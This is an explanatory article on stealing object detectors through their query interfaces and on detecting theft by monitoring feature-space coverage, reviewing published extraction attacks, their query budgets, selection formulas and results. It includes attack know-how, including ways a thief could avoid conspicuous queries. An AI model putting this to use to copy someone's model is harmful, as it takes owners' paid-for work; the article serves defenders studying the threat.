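# Stealing Object Detectors Through Queries, and Defending Them by Monitoring Feature-Space Coverage

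## What an object detector returns, and what it means to steal one

An object detector is a machine-learning model that finds objects in images. For each object it returns a rectangle (the box), a class such as "car" or "pedestrian" from a fixed list, and usually a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driver-assistance systems use object detectors to find other road users, factories use them to spot faulty parts, and cloud companies charge customers per image to use them.

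An owner who sells access to an object detector keeps the model on a private server and shows customers only its outputs. Someone who sends it many images and trains a second model on the boxes it returns can still end up with a detector that does roughly the same job. Security researchers call this model extraction, or model stealing. One way to notice it is to monitor where an account's images fall in the model's feature space, the space of internal vectors in which the model places similar inputs close together. A customer who sends pictures from a single car park camera will probably stay in a small region of that space. A thief who wants to copy the whole model should have to range much further, so the account's feature-space coverage, the share of the space its images have reached, may reveal the theft.

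### One street image, step by step

A detector of the YOLO family ("You Only Look Once", a line of fast detectors that began in 2015) lays grids over an image and makes a prediction at every grid position. For a street photograph of 640 × 640 pixels, the grids are 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20. Together they have about 8,400 positions, the figure given in *TrackFlood* (2026), a study of attacks that slow down video tracking. Each position produces one candidate, with four box coordinates and a score for each class. Most candidates cover road, wall or sky and score close to zero.

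Suppose that five candidates are worth a look. The boxes below give the left, top, right and bottom edges in pixels.

| Candidate | Box | Class | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 300, 300, 400 | car | 0.92 | returned |
| B | 120, 300, 320, 400 | car | 0.85 | removed, duplicate of A |
| C | 220, 290, 400, 390 | car | 0.71 | returned, a second car |
| D | 450, 280, 490, 400 | pedestrian | 0.66 | returned |
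| E | 560, 200, 580, 300 | pedestrian | 0.12 | removed, really a signpost |

The confidence cut-off removes candidate E. It discards every box below a set score, because low-scoring boxes are more often false alarms. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Detection Framework for Enhanced Fire and Smoke Detection* (2025) uses a cut-off of 0.5 and calls that common practice. Some engineers tune the cut-off instead. The comparison of two image models in *Generalization vs. Specialization* (2025) does this on a separate set of validation images, using the F1 score, which balances missed objects against false alarms.

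Candidates A and B are the same car, found twice from neighbouring grid positions. To recognise duplicates, the software measures how much two boxes overlap, usually by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A and B each measure 200 × 100 pixels, an area of 20,000 pixels. They share 18,000 and together cover 22,000, so their IoU is 0.82. A and C share 7,200 and together cover 30,800, which gives 0.23.

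Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then keeps the candidate with the highest confidence, deletes every other candidate whose overlap with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats with the highest-scoring candidate left until none remain. Many implementations do this separately for each class. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.3 in its sample code. At that threshold, NMS deletes B and keeps C. In the book's face-detection example, NMS reduces 60 raw detections to two, one exactly on the centre of a face and the other within a couple of pixels.

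NMS fails where real objects overlap. If a second pedestrian stands beside D, with a box of the same size eight pixels to the right, the two boxes overlap by 0.67 and NMS deletes one of them, even though both people are real. A higher threshold keeps both boxes but lets more duplicates through. *Order Matters* (2026) reports both effects on CrowdHuman, a test set of crowded scenes. Adding NMS with a threshold of 0.7 to several detectors lowered their average precision by 0.1 to 0.3 points, while thresholds of 0.8 or 0.9 typically raised it by 0.1 or 0.2. These average changes are small, but they may matter more to an owner whose cameras watch a station platform.

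Some recent detectors do not need NMS. *YOLO26* (2026), an analysis of the detector of that name, lists the early YOLO models as all depending on NMS and YOLOv10, from 2024, as working without it. YOLOv10 is trained to give a high score at only one position per object. RT-DETR, a detector from a different family, has 300 prediction slots, and its training pairs each real object with exactly one of them. With or without NMS, the customer receives the same kind of answer.

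Detectors also differ in how many stages they use. A two-stage detector, such as Fast R-CNN, first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each region with a separate part of the model. A one-stage detector, such as a YOLO model, predicts boxes and classes together in a single network, which makes it faster.

For the street image, the customer receives three detections, A, C and D, each with its box, class and confidence. The server doesn't return the other candidates, and it usually omits the scores for the second- and third-ranked classes, so a thief sees much less than the model computed.

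### Scoring a detector

To measure a detector's accuracy, testers run it on images in which people have drawn the true boxes. For each class, they go through the detections from most to least confident. A detection counts as correct if it overlaps a true box of that class by at least a set amount and no earlier detection was matched to that box.

Suppose the test images contain three pedestrians and the detector returns three boxes for that class, of which the first and third are correct. After the first box, precision (the fraction of boxes that are correct) is 1 and recall (the fraction of pedestrians found) is 0.33. After the third box, both are 0.67, and the detector never finds the remaining pedestrian. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, here about 0.56. The mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of this value over all classes.

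The result depends on how much overlap testers require. mAP50 counts a box if it overlaps the true box by at least 0.5, so even a fairly loose box passes. mAP50:95 averages the results at ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. A box with an overlap of 0.67 passes the first four thresholds and fails the other six. The same detector therefore scores lower on mAP50:95 than on mAP50, often by a lot, and the two scores are not directly comparable.

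### Copying a model through its own interface

Model stealing predates attacks on image models. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, surveyed more than 100 papers on the subject and found one from 2005, but most of the literature dates from 2016 onwards. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked the pay-per-prediction services that Amazon and BigML then offered. Their simplest attack recovers a logistic regression model by solving linear equations. The model takes an input x of d numbers and returns a confidence p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)), where w and β are the secret parameters. Rearranging gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β, which is linear in the d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 random queries almost always suffice to solve for them.

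The researchers used 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy a handwritten-digit recognition model on Amazon's service. Their longest attack, on a decision tree at BigML, took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. Each copy matched its original on every input they tested. They attacked models they had trained in their own accounts, and they informed the affected services. They also tested the obvious countermeasure of returning only the class. For several kinds of model, they could still make copies that matched the original on more than 99% of the input space, using up to 100 times as many queries.

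Solving equations for the parameters is impractical for a modern object detector, which has millions of them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that for deep networks the equations become hard to write down, let alone solve. The thief instead copies the detector's behaviour by training another model on its outputs.

The *victim model* is the deployed model that the attacker copies; other papers call it the target, oracle or mentor. The *substitute model* is the copy, also called a surrogate, student, knockoff or copycat. The *query budget* is the number of inputs the attacker sends to the victim, which price and rate limits usually restrict. Zhao and colleagues formally define the attacker's problem as finding the set of at most B inputs, where B is the budget, whose answers carry the most information about the victim. Attackers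 can't compute this set directly, so they use rules of thumb, such as sending the images on which the current substitute is least certain.

Researchers usually judge a substitute detector by its *relative mAP*, which is its mAP50 divided by the victim's on the same test images. A substitute at 0.45 against a victim at 0.60 has a relative mAP of 0.75. This compares how often each model is right, but two detectors can be right equally often while missing different objects. Researchers call the degree to which the substitute makes the same mistakes as the victim its fidelity. Tramèr and colleagues measured fidelity directly, as the share of inputs on which the two models disagree.

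### What the thief has to work with

Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) set out the assumptions for stealing detectors most clearly in *MEAOD*. The attacker can only send images and read the box, class and confidence returned for each detected object. The attacker also knows the list of classes, either from the documentation or from sending sample images. They consider an attack good if it yields a model that works like the victim, takes less time and computing than training the victim did, and uses few enough queries that the owner does not notice.

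Attackers differ in what they know about the architecture. In the *grey-box* case they know it and can train a substitute of the same or a similar design. In the *black-box* case they have to guess. Tramèr and colleagues, like many others, use "black-box" in an older sense, for any model that outsiders can reach only through queries, so their term also covers the grey-box case.

Attacks also differ in the images available to the attacker. In the setting Li and colleagues call data-sufficient, the attacker has plenty of unlabelled images of the same kind as the victim's training data, from public datasets or a web search. Such images are usually easy to find for a street-scene detector, but someone copying a detector for X-ray inspection of welds may have only a handful of real images or none, and must then generate the rest. *T2S* (2026), a paper on marking models against theft, describes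 the same two sources of queries, real stand-in data and synthetic images, and says either can produce a copy comparable to the original if the attacker sends enough queries.

This threat model excludes theft of the weight file and leaks through the hardware's timing or power use. An owner who ships the model inside a phone app faces those problems too, and monitoring queries will not help with them.

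### Why anyone bothers

The most obvious reason to steal a detector is to save money. Oliynyk and colleagues list what an owner pays for: gathering samples, having experts label them, choosing a design and its settings, and training, often over several rounds. Labelling is a large expense for detectors because someone has to draw a box around each object in each picture. A thief gets the boxes for the price of a query. Tramèr and colleagues add that a customer may steal a model to stop paying for predictions. In 2016 Google's minimum price was $0.50 per 1,000 predictions, and a regular user could recover the cost of an extraction.

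An attacker can also use a copy to prepare adversarial images, which are images altered, often so slightly that people do not notice, to make a model misread them. Finding the right alteration takes many trials, or knowledge of how the output changes with each pixel. A local copy provides both, free of charge and out of the owner's sight, and the attacker can then try the finished image on the victim. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, list this use of a copied model, along with attempts to recover the victim's training data. Zhao and colleagues cite work on altered traffic signs as a use of copied driving models.

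Attackers with these motives need different copies. One who wants free labels needs a copy that is accurate on their own scenes, while one who wants to hide from a camera needs a copy that shares the victim model's weaknesses, perhaps only for the pedestrian class. The second attacker may need far fewer queries, over a narrower range of images.

### What the contract says

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a ready-made image-analysis service called Rekognition. The 11 May 2026 version of the AWS service terms forbids customers to use Rekognition and other AWS AI services to generate content "for the express purpose of training an AI model or service", or for developing a substantially similar one, except where the service permits it. A separate clause forbids any attempt to extract the model, its parameters or its weights, or to reproduce the training data. It is debatable whether a substitute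 trained on returned boxes is an "extracted" model under the second clause, but the attack is hard to justify under the first.

The first clause covers much more than theft. A shop chain that uses Rekognition to label its own photographs, so that it can train a small model for its own cameras, also has the forbidden purpose, even though its model competes with no other product. Anthropic's terms for its language models, which AWS reproduces in *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, are narrower on this point because they bar customers from training *competing* models and from duplicating the service. A detector's owner has to choose between the two wordings when drafting terms, and the choice determines which flagged accounts have broken a rule.

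The terms also matter for monitoring. AWS reserves the right to store images that customers send to Rekognition and use them to improve the service, unless the customer opts out. That permission is for product development, so an owner who plans to record each account's queries to look for extraction should ask for permission for that purpose too.

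## How stealing a detector differs from stealing a classifier

An image classifier gives a single set of probabilities for a whole picture, with one probability for each class on its list and a total of 1. Most research on model stealing concerns classifiers, so an owner who wants to protect an object detector needs to know which parts of that research also apply to detectors.

### Copying a classifier with public photographs

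Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, asked whether a thief could copy a classifier without knowing its design, its training images or even what its classes mean. They trained four victim models, one each for 256 kinds of everyday object, 200 bird species, 67 types of indoor scene and five stages of diabetic eye disease. The thief sends a victim model photographs from a public collection and records the probabilities it returns. A network that already recognises general photographs is then trained further to reproduce those probabilities.

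With 60,000 photographs drawn at random from either of two public collections, the substitutes reached between 0.81 and 0.96 of the victims' accuracy. Of the victims' subjects, the collections included over 40% of the everyday objects, at most 15% of the indoor scenes, at most 1% of the 200 bird species and none of the stages of eye disease. The bird substitutes still reached 0.86 and 0.89, even though many of their training examples paired a picture of something else with probabilities for birds.

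*Knockoff Nets* also tested a program that used the victim's answers to choose which kinds of photograph to send next. When the collection included the victim's own training images, this program needed 10,000 queries to match what random choice achieved with 60,000 on the bird model. When it didn't, the gain was mostly marginal. A copy of a commercial face-analysis service reached 0.76 to 0.82 of the service's accuracy for $30 in fees. Knockoff Nets is still used as a test attack, for instance in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026).

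### Copying a classifier without photographs

A thief who has no suitable photographs can use a data-free extraction attack. In the version proposed in *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020), a generator network turns random numbers into images, which the victim and the substitute both classify. The thief adjusts the substitute to reduce the disagreement between the two and adjusts the generator to increase it, so the generator keeps producing images on which the copy is still wrong. To adjust the generator, the thief has to know how the victim's answer changes with the image. The thief can't look inside the victim, so the attack sends slightly altered versions of the same image and compares the answers, which takes many queries.

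The substitute reached 99% of the victim's accuracy on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) after 2 million queries, and 92% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) after 20 million. Orekondy and colleagues put the price of image services at $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries in 2018, so the CIFAR-10 attack would have cost $20,000 to $40,000, and a 60,000-query attack at most $120. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) similarly compares the millions of queries used by data-free attacks with the thousands used by Knockoff Nets.

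More recent attacks start from a better generator. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) uses Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, so that even the first query is a plausible picture. With 2,000 queries that each returned only the top class, its substitute agreed with an SVHN victim on 52.1% of inputs. This is a poor copy of a ten-class model, but the attack used a thousandth as many queries as the 2020 attack.

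Truong and colleagues also measured how much the choice of photographs matters when a thief has some. Their CIFAR-10 victim had an accuracy of 95.5%. Queries from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more classes, gave a substitute with 93.5%, while house numbers gave at most 66.6% and handwritten digits at most 37.2%. The victim trained on house numbers was much easier to copy, and even random noise gave a substitute with over 84%. In Knockoff Nets, by contrast, largely unrelated photographs worked well, probably because they were more varied. Orekondy and colleagues drew on collections with hundreds of categories, while house numbers and digits all look much alike.

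### Why full probabilities help

Suppose a classifier with four classes scores a picture 0.60 for car, 0.35 for van, 0.04 for bus and 0.01 for bicycle. If the server returns only "car", the thief learns which side of a border the picture falls on. If it returns all four scores, the thief also learns that the picture is close to the border with vans and far from bicycles.

A thief who sees a classifier's probabilities can also recover its logits, the raw scores it computes for each class, up to a constant added to all of them. The classifier converts each logit v_i to a probability with p_i = e^(v_i) / Σ e^(v_j), so ln p_i − ln p_j = v_i − v_j for any two classes. Truong and colleagues train the substitute on recovered logits because the more usual comparison of probabilities gives a training signal that weakens as the substitute approaches the victim.

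Orekondy and colleagues tested the effect of returning less of the model's output. On the 256-class model, returning only the top class cut the substitute's accuracy to between 0.76 and 0.84 of its original level. Returning the top two probabilities raised it to 0.91, and the top five to 0.96. Rounding all the probabilities to two decimals left it at 0.99, so rounding is almost no defence.

### What changes with a detector

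*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), a study of Knockoff Nets, states that the attack assumes the service returns a complete probability vector for every legitimate query. A detector's server returns no such vector, and for some images it returns nothing. Several other differences matter, and some help the thief.

A detector predicts where each object is as well as what it is, and the substitute must learn both. Many attacks on classifiers save queries by sending the images whose class the substitute is uncertain about. A substitute detector can classify a bus with high confidence and still misplace the edge of its box, and a method that considers only classes will skip that image. Li and colleagues identify this as a cause of wasted queries, so their attack scores each image on uncertainty about both class and box position. The owner also benefits from the boxes, because each has four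 coordinates that the owner can shift slightly or mark, and a classifier's output has no equivalent.

The thief also gets many labels per query. Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, ran a pre-trained detector over two common test sets. In 10,000 driving photographs from BDD-100K, it found 185,945 objects of the set's own classes, about 19 per image. In 4,952 photographs of everyday scenes from PASCAL VOC, it found 12,648, fewer than three per image. A thief who sends 10,000 street scenes may therefore collect well over 100,000 labelled boxes, compared with 10,000 labels from a classifier. The extra boxes are less useful than that ratio suggests, because cars in one street look much alike. Still, an owner who limits or prices queries by the image will underestimate how much labelled data a customer sending street scenes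 receives, and should also count returned objects.

Classes that are rare in the thief's photographs are harder to steal from a detector than from a classifier. Li and colleagues give the example of a driving detector trained to find traffic cones, when the thief's photographs show mostly pedestrians and vehicles. A classifier assigns some probability to every class for every picture, which is how the bird substitutes could learn species that were missing from the thief's photographs. When a photograph contains no cone, a detector normally returns no box for one, so the thief learns almost nothing about cones. The loss is clear in the mAP, which weights all classes equally. If a substitute fails completely on two classes out of ten and matches the victim on the rest, its relative mAP is about 0.8, even if those two classes rarely appear on the road.

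A thief whose images lack some classes can search the web for those classes by name, as Li and colleagues do. The resulting queries may be the part of the theft that the detector's owner can see most easily. If an account sends ordinary traffic for days and then hundreds of pictures of cones, its queries are reaching parts of the feature space that few customers' queries reach. A road-maintenance firm would do the same, though, so the change alone is weak evidence of theft.

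The missing probabilities also change how the thief trains the copy. To imitate a detector closely, the thief would compare the raw predictions of victim and substitute at every grid position, but non-maximum suppression and the confidence cut-off remove nearly all of these before the answer leaves the server. Li and colleagues conclude that the thief can only train the substitute with its ordinary loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), treating the returned boxes as if a person had drawn them. The label-only result for Knockoff Nets gives a rough idea of how much this weakens the copy, but it comes from a classifier and may not transfer. The owner of a detector also has less left to withhold than the owner of a classifier, because the detector already follows the usual advice to return fewer probabilities, and little besides the confidence score can be removed without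 damaging the service.

Finally, the victim's answers contain mistakes that the thief can't easily see. The victims that Li and colleagues attacked had a mAP50 between 0.55 and 0.79, so they missed many objects and reported some that were not there. If the victim overlooks a pedestrian, training on its answer teaches the substitute to treat the pedestrian as background. Li and colleagues remove spurious boxes by discarding those below a confidence threshold set separately for each class. They restore missing boxes by running the substitute on the same image at several sizes and adding any object that it finds consistently.

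These repairs can make the copy more accurate and less like the victim. That helps a thief who wants a working detector, but probably not one who wants to prepare adversarial images. The owner also loses some evidence, since shared mistakes are one sign that a model is a copy.

### Do detectors return nothing for unfamiliar images?

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data the model was trained on, such as a photograph of a teapot sent to a street-scene detector. In their attack paper, Li and colleagues write that detectors "typically do not provide any response" to such inputs, and that thieves therefore can't use them as they do against classifiers. Largely the same team then built a coverage monitor on this claim in *Protecting Object Detection Models From Model Extraction Attack via Feature Space Coverage* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2024). They argue that the server filters out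 low-confidence boxes, so only familiar images give meaningful results, and a thief has to send realistic images that cover as many features as possible.

There are good reasons to believe part of this. A classifier has to divide a total probability of 1 among its classes, even when the image shows none of them. A detector trains on images that are mostly background, so it learns to report nothing where there is no relevant object. *YolOOD* (2024) uses this ability to separate relevant objects from irrelevant ones to recognise unfamiliar images. Orekondy and colleagues saw the same behaviour in the face-analysis service, which returned probabilities only for faces that it found. They sent only pictures of faces, since a picture without one would have wasted a query.

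Neither paper by Li and colleagues measures how often detectors return nothing, but Wu and colleagues report relevant numbers. They collected 1,000 images of objects that resemble the known classes without belonging to them, and 1,000 images of very different objects or plain backgrounds. They ran two YOLOv10 detectors on both sets at a confidence cut-off of 0.25, the usual default for YOLO models, and counted the boxes, all of which should be false detections.

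| Detector trained on | Images sent (1,000 each) | Original detector | With a filter | Retrained | Retrained, with a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | similar objects | 946 | 443 | 326 | 134 |
| PASCAL VOC | very different | 440 | 174 | 131 | 60 |
| BDD-100K | similar objects | 701 | 363 | 133 | 80 |
| BDD-100K | very different | 666 | 371 | 85 | 47 |

The original detectors returned many boxes. The best case was the VOC detector on very different images. It returned 440 boxes for 1,000 images, so at least 560 images produced none. This supports the word "typically" for these images but doesn't establish a general rule.

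The counts may be somewhat too high. Wu and colleagues found that in an older, widely used test set of "unfamiliar" images, about 13% of the objects that detectors reported belonged to the known classes and so were not errors. They screened their own images for such objects with another detector, which may have missed some. But *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting* also describes modern detectors as typically so overconfident that their scores are an unreliable guide to which objects are unfamiliar.

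The last three columns of the table cover two measures an owner can take against this, a filter and retraining. The filter compares each detected object's internal vector with those of known objects and rejects the detection if the vector is too far from them. For the retraining, Wu and colleagues added about 2,000 images of look-alike objects to the training data as background and trained for 20 more rounds, which lowered accuracy on familiar images by about one percentage point. Together the two measures cut false boxes by 72% to 91% across YOLO, Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR detectors. Wu and colleagues wanted safer detectors, but the same steps would also leave a thief with less to gain from unfamiliar images.

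An owner can't measure this behaviour from the detector's test score. *Hallucination In Object Detection* (2021), a study of detectors that drew boxes where bicycle parts should have been but were missing, notes that low-confidence false detections barely affect mAP. The owner has to send images without known objects through the deployed service, at its real cut-off, and count the boxes it returns.

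### Could a thief use the false boxes?

A false box still carries information about the victim, just as a probability for a sparrow did when the picture showed something else. Wu and colleagues did not train copies on false boxes, so their work doesn't show how much a thief could learn this way. As a rough comparison, the BDD-100K detector returned about 0.7 boxes per unfamiliar image, while a driving photograph contains roughly 19 known objects, so a thief who wants boxes from that detector would do much better to send driving photographs. The gap is much smaller for the VOC detector, which returned 0.4 to 0.9 boxes per unfamiliar image, against fewer than three known objects in a familiar one. The argument that thieves must send familiar images is therefore strong for crowded street scenes and weaker for a general detector whose customers send pictures with one or two objects.

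An attacker can also find objects the detector knows in images from sources unrelated to its training data. Large public photo collections are full of people and cars, so someone copying a street-scene detector can send holiday photographs and still get boxes for pedestrians. Even the older test set, whose makers meant to exclude known classes, contained known objects in 104 of its 1,852 images.

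The query images don't have to be real either. Imitated Detectors, a data-free attack from 2022, builds its queries with a text-to-image model and a few real samples, and Shah and colleagues published another data-free attack on detectors in 2023. Li and colleagues object that the synthetic images in Imitated Detectors lack backgrounds and may show poor-quality objects, which limits the copy. This criticism applies to the image generators of the time, and generators have improved a great deal since.

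The claim holds best against a generator that starts from random noise, like the one in the 2020 attack on classifiers. If the detector returns an empty list for a noise image, it will usually return another for a slightly altered version, so the thief cannot tell how to improve the generator. A thief who starts with a trained image generator, as Thesia and Suthar do for classifiers, avoids most of this problem, and a monitor that looks only for unfamiliar images would probably miss the thief's queries.

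The case for variety is stronger than the case for realism, because it doesn't depend on the detector returning nothing. A substitute can learn the victim's behaviour only in the regions that the queries reach, and the gap between 93.5% and 66.6% in the CIFAR-10 experiment suggests how much a narrow choice of images can weaken the substitute. A thief who wants all the classes therefore has to send varied images, whether real or synthetic, but one who wants only pedestrians in daylight may look much like the customer with the car park camera.

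## What published attacks recovered, and how to estimate your own exposure

At least four published attacks copy object detectors, and they differ mainly in where the thief's images come from. Imitated Detectors, SODM and an attack by Shah and colleagues generate most or all of the images, while MEAOD selects real photographs. In the main results, the copies reached about 65% to 95% of the victim's mAP50 with roughly 10,000 to 30,000 queries. An owner can't apply those percentages directly to another detector, because they depend heavily on the thief's images and on how good the victim was.

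### Attacks that generate their images

*Imitated Detectors* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) is the earliest of the four attacks. It starts from a few real images and uses a text-to-image model to generate more objects of the victim's classes from written descriptions. Li and colleagues did not compare MEAOD with this attack because its code is not public, but *SODM* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) reports that a copy made with *Imitated Detectors* reached 0.80 of the victim's mAP50 with 12,000 queries.

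Zhang and colleagues' SODM attack needs less prior knowledge. The thief doesn't know the victim model's classes, so the attack starts with web photographs of many kinds of object. The thief records every class the model detects with confidence above 0.8. ChatGPT then writes descriptions of scenes containing those classes, and the image generator Stable Diffusion draws them. The thief also makes two altered versions of each picture, one with a random patch erased and one with small changes designed to mislead a publicly available detector. If the model's output changes between versions, the thief learns something about what the model relies on.

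The victim was a RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, with an mAP50 of 0.769 on the 20 everyday classes of PASCAL VOC. A copy with the same design reached 0.86 of the victim's mAP50 when trained on the plain generated pictures and 0.95 when trained on the misleading versions. A Faster R-CNN copy, with a quite different design, still reached 0.93, but a copy using SSD, an older one-stage design, reached at most 0.77.

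Zhang and colleagues report that the 0.93 result took 8,993 queries, but that count is too low. In their published algorithm, the thief sends all three sets of pictures to the victim before deciding which combination to train on. The sets contain 9,633, 9,460 and 9,155 pictures, so the thief sends at least 28,000 queries, not counting the web photographs. The 8,993 figure is also supposed to be the size of two of the sets combined, yet it is smaller than either of them.

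An owner watching this attack would see many pictures arrive in up to three nearly identical versions. A thief can avoid this by sending only the plain pictures, which lowers the RetinaNet copy's score from 0.95 to 0.86 but the Faster R-CNN copy's by only about a point.

In *Data-Free Model Extraction Attacks in the Context of Object Detection* (2023), Shah and colleagues train a generator network to produce the queries, as data-free attacks on classifiers do. They extend the method to box coordinates, which are continuous numbers rather than classes, and find that the result depends heavily on the loss function and the generator's design. They describe the number of queries only as reasonable. An account running this attack would probably send images unlike anything a customer would photograph, at least early on.

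Researchers disagree about whether data-free attacks are affordable. In *DisGUIDE*, Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues judged earlier ones infeasible against services that charge per query, because they send so many queries. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) found that an attack on a classifier doesn't need millions of queries. Using images generated with Stable Diffusion and at most 45,000 queries, they matched earlier data-free attacks with about a hundredth of the queries. SODM suggests the same is true of detectors, at least for everyday classes that an image generator can draw well.

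### How MEAOD chooses its photographs

MEAOD assumes that the thief already has a large set of unlabelled photographs of roughly the right kind. Of its 10,000 queries, 6,000 use images from this set and 4,000 use images from web searches.

To choose from the pile, the thief runs the current substitute over every remaining photograph and gives each one a score. The highest-scoring batch goes to the victim, the thief trains the substitute on the answers, and the cycle repeats. The score has a part for the class and a part for the position of each object that the substitute finds:

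U_c = C × (1 − (p₁ − p₂))²

U_p = Σ_j (1 − IoU(b₀, b_j))

Here C is the substitute's confidence that an object is present, and p₁ and p₂ are its two highest class probabilities. The substitute usually proposes several boxes for one object; b₀ is the most confident box and the b_j are the others. A photograph's score is the sum of U_c × U_p over its objects.

Suppose the substitute detects a vehicle with C = 0.8 and gives it a probability of 0.50 for car and 0.40 for van. U_c is 0.8 × 0.9², or 0.65. If two other boxes overlap the best one by 0.9 and 0.7, U_p is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, and the vehicle adds 0.26 to the score. If the probabilities were 0.95 for car and 0.02 for van, the same boxes would add less than 0.002.

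Li and colleagues added the position term to catch objects that the substitute recognises but misplaces. Multiplying the two terms largely defeats that purpose, because a bus classified with near certainty scores close to zero however badly its box fits. The score is also summed over objects, so crowded photographs tend to score higher. The owner can therefore expect this part of the attack to send busy scenes full of ambiguous objects, probably in bursts with pauses while the thief retrains.

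For the web images, the thief counts how many boxes of each class have come back to find the rare ones, and adds the setting to each search, such as "road" to "traffic cone". Many search results are irrelevant, so the thief runs the substitute over them and computes

S = α × mean(confidence) + std(confidence) × size

where α is a fixed weight. A high average confidence suggests that the picture resembles the victim's scenes. A wide spread of confidences (std is the standard deviation) suggests clear objects against a plain background. The size of the image counts because larger images tend to contain more information. The best-scoring 4,000 go to the victim.

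The thief can restore missing boxes by comparing the substitute's detections across image sizes. For each object the substitute detects, the thief takes the best-overlapping box at each size and uses the smallest of those overlaps as the object's score. If the overlaps are 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60, the score is 0.60, and the thief adds the object to the labels if the score exceeds a set threshold. This happens on the thief's own computer, so the owner can't see it.

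Li and colleagues later cited MEAOD and Imitated Detectors as support for their coverage monitor, because both attacks are designed to reach as many kinds of object as possible.

### What 10,000 queries recovered

Li and colleagues trained victim detectors on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, and nuImages, a set of driving photographs. They used only the 20 COCO classes that also appear in VOC, and merged the nuImages labels into ten classes. The thief drew on the training photographs of VOC for the everyday task and of BDD-100K for the driving task. The table gives the mAP50 of the victim and the copy, the relative mAP, and, for comparison, the relative mAP when the photographs were chosen at random.

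| Task | Victim | Copy | Victim's mAP50 | Copy's mAP50 | Relative mAP | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | YOLOv5 | YOLOv5 | 0.641 | 0.457 | 71.3% | 62.2% |
| COCO | YOLOv7 | YOLOv7 | 0.697 | 0.455 | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| COCO | YOLOv7 | YOLOv5 | 0.697 | 0.454 | 65.1% | 55.7% |
| COCO | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | 0.653 | 0.424 | 64.9% | 57.7% |
| COCO | Fast R-CNN | YOLOv5 | 0.554 | 0.447 | 80.7% | 72.2% |
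| COCO | YOLOv5 | YOLOv7 | 0.641 | 0.435 | 67.9% | 62.6% |
| nuImages | YOLOv5 | YOLOv5 | 0.719 | 0.579 | 80.5% | 70.2% |
| nuImages | YOLOv7 | YOLOv7 | 0.794 | 0.554 | 69.7% | 55.3% |
| nuImages | YOLOv7 | YOLOv5 | 0.794 | 0.576 | 72.5% | 61.2% |
| nuImages | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | 0.742 | 0.552 | 74.4% | 64.8% |
| nuImages | Fast R-CNN | YOLOv5 | 0.615 | 0.523 | 85.0% | 67.0% |
| nuImages | YOLOv5 | YOLOv7 | 0.719 | 0.543 | 75.5% | 61.1% |

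Five of the twelve copies, four of them on COCO, fell short of the "over 70%" in Li and colleagues' summary of these results. Knowing the victim's architecture made little difference. Copies reached 65% to 81% when thief and victim used the same architecture and 65% to 85% when they did not.

Random photographs from the pile already gave 55% to 72%, so MEAOD's selection, web images and label repair together added between 5 and 18 percentage points. Li and colleagues also adapted CloudLeak, an attack on classifiers that chooses queries by uncertainty. The adapted version beat random choice in eight of the twelve runs, usually by about two points or less. An owner who assumes that only sophisticated thieves are dangerous will therefore underestimate the risk, because someone with a suitable photo collection and none of these techniques gets most of the result.

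Li and colleagues also tested the parts of the attack separately, with YOLOv5 as both victim and copy. Without the web images, the copy reached 67.1% on COCO instead of 71.3%. On nuImages it reached a mAP50 of 0.552 instead of 0.579, which is 76.8% of the victim's score instead of 80.5%. (The paper prints 80.5% for both nuImages runs, but that doesn't match the lower mAP50.) Leaving out the web images, which are conspicuous queries, therefore lowers the copy's score by only about four points.

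As the number of queries grew from 5,000 to 25,000, the relative mAP of the YOLOv5 copies rose and then levelled off, reaching at most about 86%. When Li and colleagues targeted only the most frequent nuImages classes, the copies became more accurate on those classes. This matters for an owner whose valuable classes are also common, such as pedestrians.

### How much of this came from the victim?

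Relative mAP can make a poor copy look like a successful theft. The highest relative mAP in the table, 85.0%, belongs to the nuImages copy with the lowest mAP50. Its relative mAP is high because its victim, a Fast R-CNN, was the weakest of the four victims.

The COCO results raise a bigger doubt, because the copies' scores there probably depended mostly on the photographs and the training. A YOLOv5 copy scored 0.454 when it learned from YOLOv7 and 0.447 when it learned from Fast R-CNN, although YOLOv7's own mAP50 was 0.697 and Fast R-CNN's was 0.554. If the copies had absorbed much of what made YOLOv7 better, the gap between them should have been wider. On nuImages the gap was wider, at 0.576 against 0.523, so the victim's quality did matter there.

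VOC and BDD-100K both come with boxes drawn by people, but Li and colleagues ignored these labels to simulate a thief who had none. This is a fair way to simulate the attack, but it leaves out a comparison with a YOLOv5 trained on the same VOC photographs with their original labels and tested on COCO, which would show how well the thief could have done without the victim. The main paper compares the attack with random choice and CloudLeak, which both use the victim's answers.

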